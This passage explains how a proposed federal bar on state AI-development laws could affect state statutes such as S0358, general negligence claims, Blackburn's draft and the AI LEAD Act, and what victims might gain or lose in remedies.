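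A bar on state laws about AI development could block a statute like S0358 or the Institute's product bill, because both single out the companies that develop models. A general negligence claim would be more likely to survive, since the same rule applies to drivers and doctors, but the outcome would depend on the bar's wording. Blackburn's draft expressly preserves generally applicable law, including common law, and the AI LEAD Act would let states give victims stronger protection than the federal minimum. The bill in the September Senate talks would also have overridden state AI laws. If Congress passed such a bill and left enforcement entirely to the government, victims could lose the stricter state rules without gaining a federal claim.
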